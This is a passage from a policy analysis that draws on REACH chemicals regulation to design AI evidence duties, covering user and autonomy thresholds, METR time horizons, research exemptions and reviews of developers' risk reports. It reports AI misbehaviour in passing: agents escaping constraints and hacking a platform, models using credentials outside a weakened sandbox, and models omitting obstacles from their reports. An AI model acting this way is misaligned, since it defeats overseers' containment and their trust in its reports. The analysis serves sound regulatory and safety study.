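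Even with an accurate count, the developer of an open-weight model could not follow the staged release described above. It cannot read conversations on other companies' servers, limit the model to a million uses a day or recall the copies if something goes wrong. A host can monitor its own customers, but if it handles 2% of all use, it will see roughly 2% of the failures. Open-weight developers should therefore do more of their testing before release, with the amount perhaps based on how widely people used their previous model. This would be hard on a small developer whose model turned out to have few users, so a law might exempt developers with no record of wide use from everything except the tests for catastrophic abilities.

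Counting users is also difficult when people reach a model through another company's product. A developer may have one account for a travel agency whose booking assistant serves 3 million holidaymakers. Röttger and colleagues would have the travel agency report its users too, and they consider the resulting double counting negligible. The law could instead count requests, which the developer can see whichever product they come from. Requests are also closer to the N in the formula than users are, since one person may use a model once a month and another all day. But a single task may involve one request or several hundred, so the law would have to define a "use" carefully.

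The AI Act's rules apply to a model, while the DSA's apply to a service. This difference matters for products that change models often, as ChatGPT has while keeping its name. If the law counted users separately for each model, every new model would start at zero and fall in the lowest tier, even if it inherited 100 million users on its first day. Counting the service's users avoids this, provided that the developer must supply evidence for whichever model the service is running.

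### Duties that arrive after the exposure

ChatGPT's search feature passed the EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users at least 15 months before the resulting duties apply. It had 11.2 million monthly EU users as of October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Six months later the average was 120.4 million, nearly three times the threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that the Commission was by then assessing whether to designate the service. One difficulty was deciding whether a chatbot that composes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. The Commission designated the service in August 2026, and the duties apply from January 2027.

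Some of that delay came from fitting a new kind of product into an older legal category, which a law written for AI could avoid. But averaging also causes delay. Suppose a new service attracts 60 million users in its first month and keeps them. If the months before its launch count as zero, its six-month average is only 40 million after four months and passes 45 million in the fifth. With the four months that the DSA allows for compliance, the service would operate for at least nine months before the duties applied. SB 53 has a similar lag because it uses the previous year's revenue.

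Under REACH, exposure can also grow faster than the evidence, but chemical sales seldom triple in half a year. If a harm appears quickly, most of the damage may occur within a few months.

An AI law could instead require the evidence before a model's use grows. A developer that hosts its own model can limit accounts or daily requests, so the law could allow it up to a million uses a day on the first set of evidence and more only after it files the next. Users would sometimes have to wait for a popular product, and might switch to a rival abroad in the meantime. A company with a large existing audience would have to release each new model to a fraction of its users first, or finish more of the testing beforehand. Nobody can impose such a limit on an open-weight model after publication, so the law would have to rely on a forecast of use, which the developer would have an incentive to understate.

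## Autonomy as the measure of scale

A bank could have an AI model draft letters for its staff to check, or it could let the model send them unchecked. The training compute and the number of users are the same either way, but the second arrangement is riskier because the model has more autonomy. Autonomy is how much a system does, and for how long, without a person approving its steps. It increases the hazard, because a system that can run programs or spend money can do harm that a system that only answers questions cannot. It also increases exposure, because the system does more before anyone notices a mistake.

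Suppose a company has an AI agent, a system that takes actions towards a goal, pay its invoices. The agent makes r payments an hour, a proportion p of them go to the wrong account, and a clerk reviews the work every T hours:

expected errors before a review = r × T × p

If the agent makes 60 payments an hour and gets one in 10,000 wrong, it makes 1,440 payments between daily reviews, with 0.14 expected errors. With weekly reviews, it makes 10,080 payments, with about one expected error. If a clerk properly checks every payment before it goes out, no error gets through, although the model is no more reliable than in the other two cases.

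The number of unreviewed actions, r × T, is probably the closest equivalent to tonnage for autonomy. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 measures it. Most attempts to grade autonomy use levels instead.

### Levels of autonomy

Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote control of undersea equipment. It also cites the levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that can anchor regulation. For AI agents it adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which depend on the user's role:

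| User's role | Division of work | Invented example: an agent that runs a shop's website |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action | The owner tells the agent to change a price |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and act together | They share the work of redesigning a page |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | The agent redesigns the page and asks which photographs the owner likes |
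| Approver | The agent asks only in specified risky situations | The agent runs the site but asks before refunding more than €500 |
| Observer | The user can only monitor | The owner reads the agent's log |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capabilities, and suggest that agents could carry certificates stating their level. An authority could determine the level from a product's design before anyone knew whether the product was dangerous. Tonnage has the same advantage as a trigger for duties under the EU's chemical registration law, since it can be measured before anyone knows whether a chemical is dangerous.

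But the user's role does not show what the agent can reach. An observer-level agent that sorts holiday photographs is less worrying than an approver-level agent that orders drugs for a hospital. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore uses two five-level scales, one for human involvement and one for "agency", meaning the data and systems open to the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) grades systems by the rights they exercise without a human at the moment of action. On its six-level scale, the right to use tools begins at level three, the right to act at level four and the right to delegate at level five.

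*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) identifies at least five dimensions of autonomy: the length of the task, the range of possible actions, the openness of the environment, the authority that people have delegated, and the ability to create further agents. The paper avoids a single scale where it can, because risk comes from combinations of these dimensions, but it still sorts its scenarios into five levels, from systems that only advise to systems that change how an institution works. A law with tiers would have to simplify in the same way. Setting the tier by the most dangerous permission an agent holds would be safer than using an average across the dimensions, since a narrow agent with control of a power station would have a modest average.

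Legislators would also have to choose their terms carefully. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several published scales, two of which use "consultant" in opposite senses. In one, a human consults the AI, while in Feng and colleagues' scale the AI consults the human and is considerably more autonomous.

### One model in two tiers

Users often choose how much autonomy an agent has. Many coding agents can either ask before each command or run without asking. Suppose a developer sells such an agent with the approval prompts switched on. A hospital keeps that setting, but a web-hosting company switches the prompts off, gives the agent the passwords to its live servers and lets it start other agents. The hospital's agent is near the bottom of any scale of autonomy and the hosting company's is near the top, although both run on the same model.

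If the law set a developer's tier by the product's default autonomy setting, it would require little evidence about a product that some customers run with no supervision. Using the highest setting anyone could achieve would put almost every general-purpose model in the top tier, because a competent programmer can write software that feeds a model's answers back to it and carries out its instructions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what an organisation permits. Its five levels describe how much autonomy an organisation allows and is willing to answer for, and it predicts that most real applications will stay in the lowest three.

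Neither the developer nor the user of a model could produce all the evidence alone. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not what users will do with the models, while users know their own plans but may never hear of those weaknesses. The businesses in between, which adapt models for particular jobs, are often smaller and less skilled than the developers. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators should allocate responsibility according to what each party knows and controls.

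REACH addresses a similar problem, because a solvent's maker does not control how customers use it. The maker's safety report describes the conditions under which each use is safe, and the maker passes these conditions on to its customers. Under Article 37, a customer who works outside them generally must write its own safety report. An AI law could copy this. The developer would test the agent up to a stated level of autonomy with stated tools, and the web-hosting company would have to provide evidence for whatever it added. Developers might state a low level to save money, though, while knowing that customers routinely exceed it. A developer that hosts its own model can see much of what customers do with it, so the law could require it to test the settings they use.

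Settings can also exaggerate how much control people have. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who must approve an AI's suggestions will start to rubber-stamp them. If an employee approves 400 requests a day at three seconds each, the agent is close to running unsupervised, whatever its settings. An authority could ask how often reviewers reject requests, or have the company insert harmful requests to test how many the reviewers catch.

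### METR's time horizon

Autonomy levels mostly describe what a model is permitted to do. The best-known measure of whether a model could use that permission is METR's time horizon. It is the length of the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. It then has the AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes people t hours is:

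P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If h is 27 hours and b is 1 (an invented value), the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours. A law would therefore have to specify which success rate it meant. A tool that works half the time may be good enough for burglary but would not be good enough for use in a hospital.

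METR says that the horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works alone, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Even when the overall success rate is 50%, the chance of success can vary widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR tested it on tasks of similar length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

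The horizon also depends on the software used with the model. METR combines each model with software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and chooses that software after trials on a small set of tasks. A developer that wanted to stay in a low tier could submit its model with poor software.

### How soon a model would cross a fixed line

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If a law set its line at H hours and that pace continued, the leading public model would cross it after:

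months = 3.6 × log₂(H / 27)

The last column shows the wait if progress fell back to a doubling time of about seven months, the pace METR found in earlier work for 2019 to 2025.

| Line | Months from November 2026 | Approximate date | Months if the doubling time were seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 2 | January 2027 | 4 |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 9 | August 2027 | 18 |
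| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 22 | Autumn 2028 | 43 |

The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act. If a new law took as long, models improving at the current pace would cross even the highest of these thresholds before it could apply. Companies' internal models would cross them sooner. Pistillo cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. If that gap still holds, the best internal horizon is already about 40 hours.

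A threshold set at 40-hour tasks can be useful even if models soon cross it. Such tasks stay roughly as hard from year to year, so the threshold keeps its meaning better than one based on compute. But the number of models above it grows quickly, and an authority that planned to examine each one closely would need more staff every few months.

It is harder to tell which side of the line a given model falls on. METR's older task set could not measure reliably above 16 hours, because the best models solved too many of the tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices, and that correcting one mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The new tasks extend the range, but Kinniment and colleagues say in their full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

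*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. This matters fairly little for a forecast, since a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, but it matters a great deal for a legal threshold of 40 hours, because nobody could say which tier the model was in. BASF and ECHA fought over tonnage even though production volumes appear in a company's accounts, and a developer close to the threshold would have much more to dispute.

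Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If tiers were set a factor of ten apart, as REACH's tonnage bands are, they would be uneven at the short end.

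The most serious doubt concerns work that a computer cannot grade. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same report, newer models were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from general capability scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so models might cross a threshold on benchmark tasks at least 18 months before they cross it on everyday research. A cautious regulator would probably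 choose the benchmark, since it is relatively easy to check whether a software attack has succeeded.

### Duties triggered by hazard alone

REACH also has duties that start at no particular volume. For the most dangerous chemicals, authorisation applies at any tonnage, and a substance becomes subject to it in four steps:

1. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepares a file showing that the substance meets one of the criteria in Article 57. These cover substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, substances that persist in the environment and build up in living things, and substances of equivalent concern, such as some that disrupt hormones.
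2. If the authorities agree, ECHA adds it to a public list of candidates. Companies that supply articles containing more than 0.1% of it must then tell their business customers.
3. ECHA recommends candidates for the authorisation list, and the Commission decides which to add and sets a date for each.
4. After that date, nobody may use the substance or sell it for use without permission, unless an exemption applies.

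Volume still affects how soon a substance joins the list, because Article 58 requires ECHA to give priority to substances with high volumes or widely dispersed uses, as well as to the most persistent ones. But once a substance is listed, a company needs permission to use it, whether it uses 5 kilograms or 500 tonnes.

The weakness is that someone must first find the hazard. REACH seldom requires long-term studies at low volumes, so a slow-acting poison made in small amounts can stay off the list for lack of evidence.

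Several AI companies have set their own thresholds of this type. In their safety frameworks, they name dangerous capabilities and commit to stronger safeguards if they find one in a model, however few people use it. Pistillo collects the thresholds for AI research from the frameworks' 2025 versions. Anthropic's included the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. Google's higher threshold was the ability to replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. OpenAI committed to evaluating whether a system could speed up AI research, including improvements to itself.

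These thresholds measure the danger more directly than any count of FLOP, users or hours, but they are vaguer. Chemists have agreed criteria for deciding whether a substance causes cancer, but there is no standard test for whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and the answer depends on the software around the model. In late 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 had not reached its threshold, but that models with highly effective supporting software might not be far from it.

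The other difference is that public bodies decide which chemicals need authorisation, and a manufacturer cannot amend the criteria, whereas an AI company writes its own threshold, runs the tests and judges the result. Under SB 53, large developers can change the frameworks they have to follow, provided they publish the new version and justify the change.

### The research exemption

Thresholds for compute, users and autonomy matter little if a model is exempt because it never leaves the laboratory. The AI Act's research exemption covers only models and systems whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development, but the Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo turns to REACH for a definition in a paper first published in December 2025. Few others have used the chemicals law to interpret AI law rather than just citing it as a precedent.

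REACH separates scientific research from product and process research. Scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product and process research is development work on a product or on the substance itself, and can extend to trials in a full-scale factory. Pistillo draws two tests from these definitions, one based on the scale of the work and the other on its purpose.

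Applied to AI, the tests would exempt a small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. They would also exempt work on understanding a model's internal computations, such as an OpenAI project that used models with an architecture similar to the outdated GPT-2. They would not exempt a model that improves the company's training methods or makes more efficient use of its chips, because that research serves the next product. A general-purpose model that also reviews contracts and writes code for staff would not be exempt either, because research would not be its "sole" purpose.

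Pistillo acknowledges problems with both tests. Some pure science is done on a large scale. One of the papers announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors. The EU's data protection law describes scientific research without reference to scale. The purpose test is also hard to apply, because a discovery about how models learn may start as pure science and become the basis of a product within a few months.

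The borrowed distinction also leads to different results in the two laws. Under REACH, product research has its own exemption from registration, which lasts five years and requires notifying ECHA. On Pistillo's reading, product-oriented AI research has no exemption once the company has put the system into service, even internally. But according to the AI Act's preamble, a developer's duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps build the company's next product would probably not meet these conditions, though no court has ruled on the question.

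### Whether an internal research model is contained

REACH relaxes its data requirements for intermediates under strict control, as it does for research. The company must rigorously contain the substance by technical means throughout its life, including cleaning and waste disposal. Only trained and authorised staff may handle it, under documented and supervised procedures. The rationale is that hazard data matter less when exposure is close to zero.

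An AI company can satisfy some of this by keeping a model's weights on guarded servers, restricting access to named staff and logging what the model does. But a model that does AI research needs computing power, the company's code and its training methods. Pistillo notes that it may also need information about the company's security and oversight systems. If the company withheld all of these, the model would be well contained but unable to do research. Barriers can also fail. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may break free of its constraints if they hinder its goal, and cite a July 2026 headline in *The Times*, "Rogue AI agent hacked rival platform by itself".

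Even if a developer never releases a model, the results of the model's work leave the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that, on those figures, AI alone would be speeding up progress about 1.7 times.

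These figures are uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. But if the central estimate is right, a model with no outside users affects everyone who will use its successors, and regulators have about half as long to prepare for each advance.

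The best argument for light evidence duties on an internal research model is that its successor will face full testing, just as a chemical company registers the finished product made from an intermediate. But the successor may also stay inside the company and be exempt for the same reason. The research model may also have written some of the tests its successor has to pass, which no chemical intermediate can do. And while an intermediate is used up in making the product, the model still exists afterwards, and the company can run as many copies as its chips allow.

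"Contained" therefore fits a small experimental model on an isolated machine, but not a model with access to the training of the next one. For a model with that access, REACH's treatment of product research, which requires notification and sets a time limit, seems a better pattern than its treatment of intermediates. The company would tell the authority what the model works on and which permissions it has, and the relief would end once the model could change its successor's training or tests without a person's approval. Five years would be far too long, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months the horizon grows tenfold in a year, and a tenfold rise in tonnage is enough to move a chemical up a band.

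## The quality of the evidence that producers supply

A scale measure determines how much evidence a producer must supply, but a dossier can contain every required part and still be of poor quality. ECHA's completeness check does not cover quality, and REACH originally required the agency to examine only 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band more closely. The best independent assessment of the rest is by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which reviewed more than 3,800 dossiers for the German Environment Agency (UBA).

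### The German study

The first of three parts covered existing substances made or imported at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015), in *REACH Compliance*, started from a list of 1,932 dossiers and managed to evaluate 1,814. They looked at eight endpoints, including genetic damage, reproductive harm, breakdown in the environment and toxicity to aquatic life, and wrote a decision tree for each. For harm from repeated doses, the tree went roughly like this:

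1. If the dossier contains a rodent study of 90 days or longer, on the registered substance and by an accepted method, the endpoint is "compliant".
2. If the company has instead proposed such a study to ECHA, the evaluators record a testing proposal.
3. If the company offers an adaptation, such as a waiver or read-across, or a study by a non-standard method, the endpoint is "complex", which means that the screening cannot settle it.
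4. If the dossier offers none of these, the endpoint is "non-compliant".

The project classed a dossier as compliant only if all eight endpoints were, and just one of the 1,814 dossiers met that standard. Another 58% had at least one non-compliant endpoint, and the remaining 42% were classed as "complex". These labels have no legal force, but they largely agreed with ECHA's conclusions in the 31 cases that ECHA had also checked officially.

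With so many endpoints undecided, the next step was to examine the adaptations. Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017), in *REACH Compliance*, did this for the same high-volume dossiers. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, then applied the method to the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes. They screened 2,053 dossiers and examined the adaptations in a random 500. The averages across endpoints came out as follows:

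| | 1,000 tonnes or more | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 34% | 45% |
| Non-compliant | 33% | 24% |
| Complex | 33% | 31% |
| Range of non-compliance between endpoints | 12% to 61% | 9% to 46% |

Slightly different figures also exist, because BfR (2018) gave interim averages at a workshop before the evaluation was finished.

Part of the middle band's better result comes from how compliance was counted. The 2020 averages treat a testing proposal as compliant, while the 2017 results class it as "complex". For repeated-dose toxicity, the middle band's compliance rate is 57% with testing proposals and 45% without them, against 43% in the high band. The evaluators were also stricter with high-volume dossiers when a company had tested a different material from the one it registered. The high band also has harder requirements, such as a study of unborn young in a second species.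 Some of the difference may still be real improvement, because the middle-band dossiers ran to March 2017, three years later than the others, and ECHA had published its framework for assessing read-across in between.

### Endpoints are not dossiers

An average non-compliance rate of 24% means that if someone picks a dossier and one of its eight endpoints at random, that endpoint has a 24% chance of falling short. The share of dossiers with at least one failure is higher and depends on how the failures cluster.

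If each endpoint failed independently at that rate, the share would be:

1 − (1 − 0.24)^8 ≈ 89%

At the other extreme, all the failures might be in the same dossiers. The share of dossiers with any failure would then equal the failure rate for the worst endpoint, toxicity to aquatic life, which was 46%. This is why Oertel and colleagues say that at least 46% of the middle-band dossiers fail on one or more endpoints. By the same reasoning, the figure for the high band is at least 61%.

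The first screening suggests that the independent case is closer to the truth. About 11% of high-band endpoints were non-compliant at that stage. If these failures were independent, 61% of dossiers would have at least one, and the observed figure was 58%.

The same arithmetic would apply to AI regulation. If developers had to run 20 evaluations and did each one properly 95% of the time, 64% of dossiers would still contain at least one bad evaluation. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a headline about "deficient" dossiers unless they also know how many requirements there were and how serious the gaps were. In the German screening, most of the non-compliant dossiers fell short on only one or two endpoints.

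### The industry's reply

The German chemical industry association VCI rejected the first results as largely unjustified. VCI (2015) made several complaints:

- The companies had written their dossiers for the 2010 deadline, but the evaluators judged them by guidance from 2014.
- REACH tells companies to avoid animal tests where they can, yet a dossier that did so could not be rated compliant.
- The screening relied on particular database fields, so it missed information that companies had entered elsewhere, for instance in the chemical safety report.
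- ECHA is supposed to evaluate dossiers centrally, by one standard, and national authorities should not run a parallel check.

The second complaint was fair. An endpoint on which a company had used read-across, even lawfully and sensibly, could be rated "complex" at best, so "one compliant dossier in 1,814" did not measure how many companies had obeyed the law. In the later parts of the study, evaluators examined the justifications for adaptations such as read-across. In the high band, this raised average compliance by 11 percentage points, but it raised non-compliance by about 22. For toxicity to aquatic life, non-compliance rose from 13% to 61%.

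The complaint about old guidance is partly justified too, particularly for read-across, but companies' duty to keep dossiers up to date weakens it. The most telling evidence on this point comes from a voluntary programme that the industry's own trade association, Cefic, has run since 2019, in which companies re-examine their dossiers. Cefic (2023) reported that companies had submitted or would submit new data or information for nearly 60% of the dossiers they re-evaluated in 2022, covering more than 690 substances. For 289 of these substances, this involved the more demanding studies in Annexes IX and X. Companies may have started with the dossiers they were most worried about, so the 60% can't be taken as an estimate for dossiers in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the criticism was largely unjustified.

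The study was lenient about read-across. When a company used it, the evaluators checked that the company had given a plausible justification and an acceptable study, but not whether the science was right.

### Read-across

Companies normally use adaptations to fill a dossier. In June 2026 ECHA published a review of how companies avoid animal tests. According to the consultancy CIRS Group, the review found that companies relied on adaptations for 36.7% of data requirements and on experimental studies for 31.9%. Read-across alone accounted for 24.4%, and companies use it most for complicated long-term effects, where new studies are the most expensive and use the most animals.

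The company infers the properties of an untested "target" substance from those of a tested "source", and has to explain why the two should behave alike. They may share the chemical group that causes the harm, break down into the same products in the body, or belong to a series in which potency changes in a regular way from one member to the next.

Such arguments can be sound, but small differences between chemicals sometimes matter a great deal. The solvents hexane and heptane differ by one carbon atom. The body turns hexane into a nerve poison, which causes nerve damage in heavily exposed workers. Heptane is far less harmful in this way. A company that registered hexane using a heptane study could write a justification that looked reasonable and still miss the nerve damage.

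In the middle band, 61% of read-across arguments passed the German check, 17% failed and the rest remained undecided, mostly because the source study followed no standard method. In the high band, 52% passed. Some of the failures were basic mistakes, with a few companies placing their chemical in a family of similar substances and then relying on a test of something outside that family.

Other companies used read-across without declaring it. Oertel and colleagues compared the material tested in key studies with the registered substance, leaving out studies that companies had labelled as read-across. The two matched in 66% of studies and differed in 28%, and in 6% it was unclear whether they matched. A mismatch may be harmless, as with two salts of the same metal, but the companies had not justified using data from a different substance. The equivalent in an AI dossier would be presenting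 results from an earlier checkpoint, or from a version without the final safety training, as results for the product.

Companies can also combine several imperfect pieces of information in a "weight of evidence" argument. Only 28% of these arguments passed in the middle band, and nearly half could not be judged either way. In one compliance decision, ECHA found such an argument deficient. The registrant had used it in place of the skin-allergy test and had based it partly on read-across from a software tool.

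### Waivers that do not meet their own conditions

REACH lists the grounds on which a company may leave out a test, and many companies cite a ground without meeting its conditions. In 35 of the 500 middle-band dossiers, companies used the specific rules for omitting the 90-day study. Ten of these dossiers met the conditions, 21 did not, and four cases were undecided.

Companies often argued that a 90-day study was unnecessary because a 28-day study had shown no harm. The law accepts this argument only if the substance is also unreactive, insoluble and impossible to inhale, with no sign that the body absorbs it and with limited human exposure. These conditions matter because the longer study is meant to detect harm that the shorter one misses. In another 47 cases the company cited no identifiable rule, and in 25 of these the evaluators considered the justification obviously insufficient or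 false.

The largest gap of this type concerned harm to unborn young. High-volume registrants must do a study in a second species, and 294 of them had neither done it nor explained why not. Counting every kind of shortfall, the evaluators estimated that 900 of the 1,814 high-volume dossiers might lack adequate data on this endpoint. Some of these would need only a proper written justification from the company, not a new animal study.

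Precise conditions made these failures easy to find. Evaluators could decide quickly when the law gave a cut-off, such as a figure for water solubility, but they usually classed a case as complex when the law called for scientific judgement. If an AI law allowed developers to skip an evaluation when it was "not relevant", almost every waiver would be complex. A rule that excused a model from biological-weapons testing if it scored below a set mark on a specified list of biology questions would at least be checkable, although somebody would have to keep the questions secret and the mark up to date.

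### Dossiers that nobody updates

A registrant has to update its dossier when its tonnage or uses change or when it learns of new hazards, but many don't. ECHA's 2021 report on REACH, quoted by the Food Packaging Forum, cites a 2019 finding that 55% of companies had no system for making updates and 18% were in breach of the duty. Hammon's *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry* summarises a study for ECHA, which found that some companies did not know about the duty, some were unsure who was responsible, and many lacked the resources. Companies that share a dossier also have little incentive to keep paying for it once they are registered.

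Dossier quality had improved by 2026 but was still a problem. In June ECHA published its fourth report on the operation of REACH, covering 2021 to 2025. In its summary, reposted by Certifico (2026), ECHA names the availability and quality of data, and "a lack of timely updates to registrations", as obstacles to evaluating chemicals and managing their risks. ECHA also reported better dossiers, according to *Five years on* (2026) from the EU's Transition Pathways Platform. CIRS Group counts 45,189 updates over the five years but also describes substantial non-compliance in many dossiers and a severe lack of toxicity data on nanoforms, which are versions of a substance made of extremely small particles.

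These accounts are compatible. ECHA chooses which dossiers to examine, so the gaps it finds do not show the quality of the average dossier, and a count of updates includes changes to contact details as well as new 90-day studies. Nobody seems to have repeated the German study on current dossiers, so it is unclear how much quality has risen since 2017.

About half of the experimental studies in the database date from before 2009. A careful rat study from 1995 is still informative, because the substance has not changed. An AI evaluation goes out of date much faster, because testers keep finding better prompts and tools and the developer may replace the model within months. An AI law that relied on developers to notice when their evidence was out of date would probably do worse than REACH. It would be simpler to give each dossier an expiry date and require earlier renewal if the developer changed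 the model or gave it new tools.

### What outside reviewers have found in AI reports

A study like BfR's would be hard to carry out on AI, because there is no legal list of tests to compare a system card with. Outsiders can more easily measure how much developers disclose. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 a year earlier. Such an index is closer to a completeness check than a compliance check, because a developer could score well by describing weak tests in full.

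METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go further, since METR checks whether the evidence supports the argument. The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), estimates a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would take harmful actions on their own and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it alongside an internal review and one by METR.

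In March, METR (2026) reviewed the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy. Anthropic sent a revised version during the review, and METR expected the public text to change to match it. In May, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic again planned changes, and METR (2026) issued an updated review to cover them. This exchange was quicker than any under REACH, where a company may take years to repair a dossier.

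In August 2026, Anthropic published a new risk report that raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR reviewed the report that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that "low" was right as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

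A regulator that checked only this report's conclusion would have accepted it. It seems better to check the evidence too, which in this case would have meant sending the report back. Limited capability is a good reason to consider a model safe today, but that reason weakens with each new model, and the developer then has to rely on the evidence that METR found inadequate.

The review also shows how much a reviewer's conclusions can depend on access. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. BfR could read full dossiers in ECHA's database whether or not the registrants agreed, whereas METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it. Anthropic deserves some credit for agreeing, since the result was unflattering, but developers with more to hide may not do the same.

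### Read-across between models

AI developers often infer one model's safety from another's. Anthropic's February argument covered Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", so the company in effect used its strongest model as a worst case for the rest. Chemical companies do something similar when they test the most potent chemical in a family and apply the result to the weaker ones.

The inference works if models can be ranked from weaker to stronger, but often they can't. In its August report, Anthropic described an unreleased model as more capable than Claude Mythos 5 in some areas and less capable in others. If a danger depends on one skill, the model that is weaker overall may pose the greater risk.

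The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer skip some of the work, notably evaluation by independent outsiders, if it can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk. Broadly, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any new way for the risk to arise or know of any difference between the models that would increase it. Like the conditions for REACH waivers, these combine a measurable test with a judgement, and a regulator will find the judgement hard to check. Requiring only that the developer know of no such difference also gives it a reason not to look very hard for one.

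Two models with the same family name can differ widely on a property that matters for safety. Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's November 2026 report on the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, a more than tenfold difference. This change was for the better, but it shows that further training can greatly alter such a property, and nothing guarantees an improvement.

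The other release is closer to what the Code describes. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A developer that ran only a few lightweight benchmarks could easily have picked ones that showed no difference.

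Chemists have a theory of why two similar molecules should act alike, and they can check it against what the body does with each. A shared architecture and training data are much weaker grounds for expecting two language models to behave alike, because a little further training can change behaviour a great deal. Read-across therefore seems more defensible for abilities than for conduct. If a model is smaller than its predecessor, had less training and does worse on every biology test, it is unlikely to be better at designing pathogens. But the developer has to test the model itself to find out whether it will tell the user about a missing file.

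### Models that recognise a test

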